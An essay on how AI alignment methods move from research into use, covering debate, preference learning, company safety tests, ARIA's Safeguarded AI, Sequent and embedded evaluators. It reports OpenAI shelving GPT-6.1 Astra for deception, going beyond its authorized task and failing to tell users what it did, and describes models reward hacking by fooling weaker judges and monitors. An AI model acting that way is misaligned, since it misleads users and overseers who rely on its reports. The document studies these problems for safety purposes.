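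Kenton and colleagues used a research model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they don't mention a released model trained with debate. As of December 2026, no company has announced one. The nearest known case is OpenAI's CriticGPT of 2024, which points out errors in computer code to the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. CriticGPT has no opponent, so it carries out at most half of a debate. OpenAI said it was beginning to use such models in its rating process.

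The lag for debate is therefore more than eight and a half years and still growing. Debate needed no regulator's permission, and two of the companies that studied it could have deployed it themselves. The early tests suggest that models were too weak to debate well, and the 2026 experiment shows that training them to debate brings new problems. Companies also had simpler methods that worked well enough for their products. It is hard to say how much each of these contributed to the delay.

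### When use comes before publication

A company can use a method before publishing it, which makes the recorded lag zero or negative. OpenAI released its model o1 on December 5, 2024. On December 20 it published *Deliberative Alignment*, which describes how it had trained o1 to recall the company's safety rules and reason about them before answering. Measured from the paper's publication, the lag is minus 15 days. The true lag starts on the day someone at OpenAI wrote the idea down, and OpenAI has not published that date.

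Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo may also have been using Claude before the Constitutional AI paper appeared. When Anthropic announced Claude in March 2023, it said the three companies had been testing it for several months. OpenAI likewise described its new monitoring system in August 2026, when the system was already running, and promised to give the details later.

| Method | First paper or draft | First use | Recorded lag |
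|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | June 2017 | January 2022 (InstructGPT) or November 2022 (ChatGPT) | 4½ to 5½ years |
| Debate | May 2018 | None reported by December 2026 | More than 8½ years so far |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | March 2023 (Claude) | 3 months |
| Deliberative alignment | December 20, 2024 | December 5, 2024 (o1) | Minus 15 days |
| Constitutional classifiers | January 2025 | May 2025 (Claude Opus 4) | Less than 4 months |
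| Interpretability in audits | March 2025 | September 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 6 months |
| Microsoft's code of conduct | September 2026 | Planned from 2027 | At least 3 months |

Historians can use Bell Labs' signed notebooks to trace an idea back to years before it was announced. Without similar records from AI companies, the lags of a few months in this table are best read as the time between two announcements. They can't be compared directly with the transistor's five to six years, which are counted from an experiment inside the laboratory. The lag for preference learning is more reliable, because its first paper came out years before there was any product to use it in.

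Microsoft's entry avoids part of this problem because the company announced its plan in advance. The start date is already public, so nobody can leave the case out if the plan slips or Microsoft abandons it. THE Journal reports in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) that the draft puts human control of a model above its capability and task completion. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. A model developed under the code would come out later still, so the lag to first use will probably be well over three months.

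### A release that alignment tests stopped

A company that deploys its own models can also respond quickly when it finds a risk. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was preparing a family of models called Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, rates Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development while it tested more safeguards, and released GPT-6 Astra later in September.

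OpenAI planned to put its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, but canceled the release on September 28. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized task and for telling users what work it had done (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the company saw high levels of deception and that the model went beyond requests without checking back.

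These are failures of alignment because the model was capable enough for the job and the danger did not depend on a malicious user. OpenAI gave up a planned product because of them, which is good evidence that alignment tests can affect a release. The test results reached decision-makers within weeks, whereas an outside evaluator would have had to get access first and then persuade the company.

The decision had a limited downside, though, because the earlier GPT-6 Astra had already been released and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. This is also a single case that became public, and nobody outside the companies knows how often a model with similar results has gone on sale.

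### Whether the methods will work on stronger models

A transistor that worked in a hearing aid in 1953 would still work there a year later, but an alignment method has to work on a new model each year, and success on one model is weaker evidence that it will work on the next. Learning from human preferences depends on people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. As models take on work that people can't easily check, they may learn to give answers that only look good. Kenton and colleagues point out that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model, as companies expect it to be.

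OpenAI helped invent preference learning and had used it in products for years, but it still trained a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it considered too deceptive to release. Preference learning may nevertheless have made the model much better than it would otherwise have been.

Google DeepMind's answer is research like the debate experiment, in which researchers deliberately used a judge weaker than the model they were training. When they weakened the judge further, the model learned to fool it sooner, but an extra round of debate made up for this. The result is encouraging for mathematics, where the researchers could check the answers, but it is weaker evidence that debate would work for the tasks that need it most, such as judging open-ended research.

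OpenAI said in August 2026 that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. It was testing smaller training runs before proceeding with its largest one. It also expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, and argues that safeguards will then improve along with the models. This may work for containment, where a test can show whether a model broke out, but it is less convincing for alignment, because a model that monitors another may share its faults.

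OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further, arguing that developers should have to document safety before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally, they would do this with a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that such arguments are hard to make rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behavior. By asking for a new argument for every run, the company in effect accepts the objection that its methods may not carry over from one run to the next.

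### Methods that also help the product

Preference learning made language models much more pleasant to use, and Constitutional AI let Anthropic replace some expensive human ratings with automatic ones. Both would have appealed to a company with no interest in safety. Companies may adopt such methods quickly and neglect others that matter more for safety but don't increase sales.

Staffing gives this some support. In a 2025 review of technical AI safety, Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting models by improving their output. Most are on AI company teams that prepare models for release. Some are mainly improving a product, so the figure probably overstates the effort on safety. The review also lists the assumptions behind iterative alignment, including that deception is hard for models and that the relevant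 capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment.

Some alignment researchers deliberately use companies' commercial incentives. Arb Research describes a group of projects that look for methods with a "negative alignment tax", meaning they make a model both safer and more capable. Companies need little persuasion to adopt such methods. But researchers who look only for these will miss any that protect people but make a model less capable.

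Companies have adopted some costly methods too. Anthropic's first classifiers raised the cost of running a model by about a quarter and blocked some harmless requests. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors. It also reports that the stricter security it introduced that summer caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

The costs OpenAI accepted when it tightened its controls are fair evidence against the claim that companies adopt only what sells. But OpenAI acted after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after seeing signs that Astra could be dangerous. A model that attacks other companies' computers creates serious legal and commercial problems for its developer. The case therefore shows that a company will accept costs to avoid harm for which others would quickly blame it. It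 is weaker evidence of what a company would do about harms that would appear years later or that nobody could trace to one developer.

The dated list doesn't settle the question either. Preference learning helped the product most but took the longest of the methods that reached use. Interpretability audits took six months, though they offered customers nothing directly. A better test would copy Richardson's study of DARPA's 1991 programs. It would take all the alignment methods that one company's researchers published in a given year, rate each method's value to the product in advance, and check which ones the company had adopted five years later.

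### Release dates and the time for testing

A company that competes for customers has a reason to shorten its tests. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, compared with months for earlier ones. According to Arb Research, Chinese companies release their models immediately after the last stage of training, which leaves almost no time for tests. Many of those models are also open for anyone to download, so a developer that later finds a fault can't withdraw every copy.

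The formal rules leave room for this pressure. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. According to AiNews, the framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, but one company's hasty release could still give another a reason to relax its requirements.

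OpenAI's main reply is that it let its schedule slip in 2026. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release next, and in August its largest planned run was still on hold. It has also moved some testing earlier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) places alignment tests at the stage when the company's own staff begin to use a model, before the public does. Launch dates put less pressure on tests at that stage, and the tests also cover the risk that a model does harm inside the company.

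Outside rules may make testing harder to skip. In May OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit a California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers loss of control over a model, among other risks. Regulation delayed AT&T's cellular service, and a required test could similarly delay an AI model. But it could also bring the alignment method used in the test into use sooner, because the company would have to use some method before selling the model.

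## Alignment research outside AI companies, 2017 to 2026

Government agencies and nonprofit institutes also do alignment research, but most of them don't release major AI models. To get a method used, they have to persuade an AI company to adopt it, send staff to work at one, or find a user elsewhere. DARPA has a similar problem with the armed services. It has also funded research on explaining and protecting AI systems.

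### Explanations and defenses from DARPA

DARPA's explainable AI program, XAI, tried to make machine learning systems explain their decisions to their users. A person who can see why a system acted is more likely to notice when it does the wrong thing. DARPA planned the program in 2015 and began four years of research in 2017, according to *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues.

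*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), an outline presented to possible contractors, covered models that can explain themselves, interfaces for showing the explanations, and the psychology of what people find explanatory. It set two kinds of test problem, data analysis and autonomy. For example, a system might flag a photograph as showing a military truck and highlight the parts of the image that influenced it most. If it highlights the snow around the truck, the analyst learns that it may miss trucks in summer.

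*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, gives the goal as systems that people can understand and "appropriately" trust. Trust has to be appropriate because an explanation can also persuade someone to accept a wrong answer. The contractors therefore tested their explanations on people, often by comparing users who saw them with users who saw only the system's answers. People generally preferred to have explanations, but the explanations improved their work only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and helped most when the system was wrong. The effort of reading explanations could also make people do worse.

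DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) program ended in 2021, and its contractors put software and papers into a public toolkit. There is no firm date for first use. In May 2022, a notice from the Pentagon's testing office, *XAI* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2022), still described autonomous systems' "current inability to explain their decisions" as a limit on their usefulness, though it may have repeated DARPA's original description. The program also had no single customer waiting for its results. A progress report, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), lists transportation, security, medicine, finance, law and the military as fields that needed explanations.

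In 2019, DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, a program to defend models against inputs designed to fool them, such as stickers that make an image classifier misread a stop sign. Contractors developed defenses and software for testing them. By 2024, about five years after the announcement, DARPA had passed some of the results to the Pentagon's central AI office, but the handover doesn't show that anyone was relying on the tools.

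### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) copied the role of program manager from DARPA. Its program directors usually serve three years and can stay for two more, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, once ran a DARPA program that used mathematical proofs to secure software.

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI program began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that AI could run systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that would check a proof of safety before letting the AI act.

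A guarantee of this kind needs a model of the world, a statement of what counts as safe, and a certificate, which is evidence that a simple program can check. Suppose an AI controls the temperature of a vaccine store. Each hour, the controller halves the gap *x* between the actual temperature and the target, and then the weather changes the temperature by at most 1 degree. The largest possible gap an hour later is

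0.5|*x*| + 1.

If the gap starts at 2 degrees or less, it can never exceed 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2 degrees. The certificate is the range from −2 to 2. Checking it takes one line of arithmetic, whereas a million hours of simulation would not prove that the gap stays in that range. Finding a certificate for a power grid is much harder, so the program's plan is for AI to search for certificates and for a small, trusted piece of software to check them. The guarantee also depends on the model's assumptions, so it no longer applies if a heat wave changes the temperature by 3 degrees in an hour.

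ARIA had set aside £18 million for a nonprofit organization to develop the machine learning its Safeguarded AI program needed, and had paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. In November 2025, close to the deadline, it canceled the competition. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so many of the planned abilities would probably arrive without ARIA's money. He already expected to choose none of the teams when a colleague suggested stopping the competition immediately. ARIA moved the £18 million to its open-source toolkit for writing and checking proofs.

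The other change affected the users. By April 2025 ARIA had funded nine teams to work on safety-critical applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains. ARIA let these projects finish but canceled the second phase and shifted its main effort to cybersecurity. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

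By late 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with a total of £22 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. ARIA was also accepting new proposals. The terms on the *Safeguarded AI* funding page include eight-week work cycles, attacks on each system by a central testing team, and support toward real-world adoption.

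ARIA's willingness to stop was a strength, since it kept the agency from spending nearly a third of the budget on something it no longer thought worthwhile. But the program gave up the goal most relevant to controlling powerful AI in general. Proving that software has no memory errors protects it from a hostile AI as well as from human hackers, but doesn't make any AI pursue what its developers intend. Only some of the new work, such as containing agents, deals directly with AI behavior.

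Companies are working on the same problem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, working with the outside firm Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. This supports ARIA's bet that AI will greatly reduce the effort such proofs take. It also means that ARIA's teams have to offer something companies won't produce anyway, such as independent attacks on the finished software or tools that no single company owns.

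Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will use the toolkit to train their models to write proofs. A proof checker is harder to fool than a set of tests because the proof has to cover every case. This could plausibly bring the toolkit into use, but ARIA has not announced that any company has committed to it. By December 2026, nearly three years after the first published plan in early 2024, no one had reported using the toolkit.

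### The UK institute's funding and Sequent

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, also pays other researchers to work on alignment. Its alignment team ran the £30 million Alignment Project. The government's October 2026 plan allocates another £120 million to the institute, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), but the money covers testing and technical standards as well as research.

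Several of the people who ran the Alignment Project are leaving to start Sequent, a nonprofit announced in June 2026. They include Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist and one of the inventors of debate. The other founders come from Timaeus, a research group that uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how neural networks learn. Sequent wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and $100 million to $150 million in initial funding. It would try to raise at least ten times as much if its early work goes well.

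Sequent's founders think AI companies mostly react to problems, using methods that work but give little insight into when they will fail. They want principled reasons to expect that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well on long tasks in the world. One possible reason is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that the chance of unsafe behavior becomes acceptably small if training goes on long enough. A hypothetical proof might show that the chance is at most 100/*n* after *n* rounds of training, so after 10,000 rounds it would be at most 1 percent.

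Such a proof might require more training than anyone can afford, or rest on assumptions that don't hold in real training. Sequent hopes to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions and then make actual training fit those assumptions as closely as possible. It doesn't expect to prove guarantees for neural networks themselves. Its founders admit that every approach they plan to try could fail.

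They give several reasons for wanting a large organization:

- Different fields can fill each other's gaps. Learning theory might show when in training a developer can best influence a model, while research on debate might show what to teach it then.
- Frequent contact speeds this up. If separate groups exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they get about six exchanges. People who talk weekly get more than 150.
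- AI companies may refuse to share their newest models with an organization that can't protect them, and a large organization can spread the cost of security over many projects.
- Sequent wants AI to do much of the research, which requires a great deal of computing. The founders expect one large organization to raise the money more easily than many small ones.

The evidence from Bell Labs for the argument about contact is mixed. Researchers and developers there shared a building, but the transistor and Unix both came from small groups. The arguments about security and computing are stronger because they concern testing an idea on a leading model, which a handful of people with a borrowed computer can no longer do.

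Sequent's founders also considered joining an AI company, which would have solved their problems with access and security. They stayed outside partly because "we might need to yell," meaning that if they find only evidence that alignment is very hard, they can say so more loudly as outsiders. They also think safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, and that urgent work on current models would draw them away from their own research, much as public demonstrations distracted the builders of DARPA's robot scout.

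Sequent's founders write that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train their largest models. Sequent may make it harder for other groups to try, since it will recruit from the same small pool of experienced researchers. The founders acknowledge this and say they may later pass some of their funding to smaller groups.

### Evaluators inside the companies

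In October 2026 Anthropic began giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators.

| Company | Evaluator | Access | Who publishes | What the company can do |
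|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six staff, similar to employees | METR | Require narrow redactions, but not veto a report |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Apollo Research | Redact confidential information and request delays |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks on site, reviewing alignment tests | Transluce | The same |
| OpenAI | METR and Goodfire | Within an agreed scope | Each evaluator | The same |

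Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describe the publication terms. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo's agreement with OpenAI also allows it to explain publicly what limited its work.

METR published two reports on November 5 under terms that let Anthropic remove any nonpublic information, which is broader than the October announcement suggests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on the missing evidence.

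METR could also disagree with its host company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can see this disagreement but can't always check who is right.

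OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes it but argues that it falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Six weeks is enough time for Transluce to review how well a set of tests detects deception, but probably not to follow a new model from early training to release.

Some dangers appear long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident involving Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells its expertise in this kind of evaluation, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the timing of the incident supports it.

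Embedding evaluators gives an outside group some of what Bell Labs gained from its branches in Western Electric's factories, since the evaluators can see how the company works. It is a much better way to get tests into use than training methods, because an evaluator can run its own test on a company's model and publish the result, but only the company can decide to train the model differently. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these arrangements may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions.

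### What outsiders gain and what they lack

An outside organization can work for years on a method that no company wants yet. Debate had gone more than eight years without use in a released model, and a company with products to ship might reasonably have dropped it. Outsiders can also publish results that would embarrass a company, although evaluators may hesitate to do so if they need that company's permission to evaluate its models again.

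The greatest disadvantage for groups outside AI companies is that they have less access to models. ARIA planned a large machine learning project and then learned that commercial progress would supply much of what it needed. Researchers inside a leading company might have seen this sooner because they can use new models before the public does. An outside group may also spend a year making a method work on a model that companies replace in the meantime.

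Governments can sometimes negotiate access to AI companies' models and computing power for outside organizations. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI will supply a planned British biosecurity laboratory with £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic will supply up to £100 million in credits and technical support. Both will also provide access to relevant models. The plan lists no similar contribution for alignment research.

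Research from outside AI companies spreads fastest when people can use it without changing a model. In March 2025 METR published a way to measure AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. By November, eight months later, Dalrymple was citing those measurements as a reason to change the program at ARIA, a funding agency. Using the measurements did not require retraining a model or asking a company to accept a less capable product.

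### DARPA practices that might help

Alignment researchers outside AI companies lack a committed user for their methods. Naming one from the start, as DARPA did for its naval planner, would help. The user would have to be someone at the company with authority over training or release, not just an enthusiastic researcher, and would have to state in advance what result would justify adopting the method.

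The Air Force supported stealth on the condition that its existing programs lose no money, which suggests a bargain for alignment research. A funder could pay for the engineers and computing needed to try a method, and an AI company could agree to test it in one training run and publish whether it worked. The company would still have to spend staff time and accept some risk of delay.

If a funder required every project to have a user, it would eliminate the projects that companies don't yet want, and those are the projects outsiders are best placed to pursue. The funder could instead follow Mervin Kelly's division between research and development, and require a user only when a project moves from theory to an expensive trial.

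A prototype would give a company something to evaluate, although DARPA's record doesn't show whether prototypes make adoption more likely. An alignment prototype would be a fairly large model trained with the method, along with measurements of the method's cost, its effect on ordinary tasks, and how the model behaves when it could gain by cheating. Outsiders with enough computing power and engineers can build one from a model that anyone can download. Only a company can show that the method still works on its strongest model.

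ARIA's cybersecurity projects already use short cycles and a separate team of attackers. An alignment funder could do the same by paying one group to develop a method and another to make it fail. The attackers would need to be independent of the developers and have enough time with the trained model to find problems its designers had not anticipated.

DARPA often lacked continuity between program managers, and ARIA has handled this better at least once. When Dalrymple stepped down after almost three years, Nora Ammann, who had worked on the program since before it began, took over, and Dalrymple stayed as an adviser. To copy this, a funder has to employ a deputy long before it needs a new manager. It is unclear whether ARIA will maintain this continuity, because no program director appears on its most recent staff list for the program, though the agency has not announced that Ammann has left.

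The UK institute has a harder version of this problem because people who ran its alignment funding are leaving together. Someone else will need to know what each grant was for and which company might want the result. ARIA will face a similar problem in 2027, when its program ends. Ammann lists maintaining the open-source toolkit as an unsolved question. Setting aside 5 percent of the £59 million would provide about £3 million, roughly the cost of one of ARIA's cybersecurity projects. That money could pay a few engineers to maintain the software and help its first users for several years.
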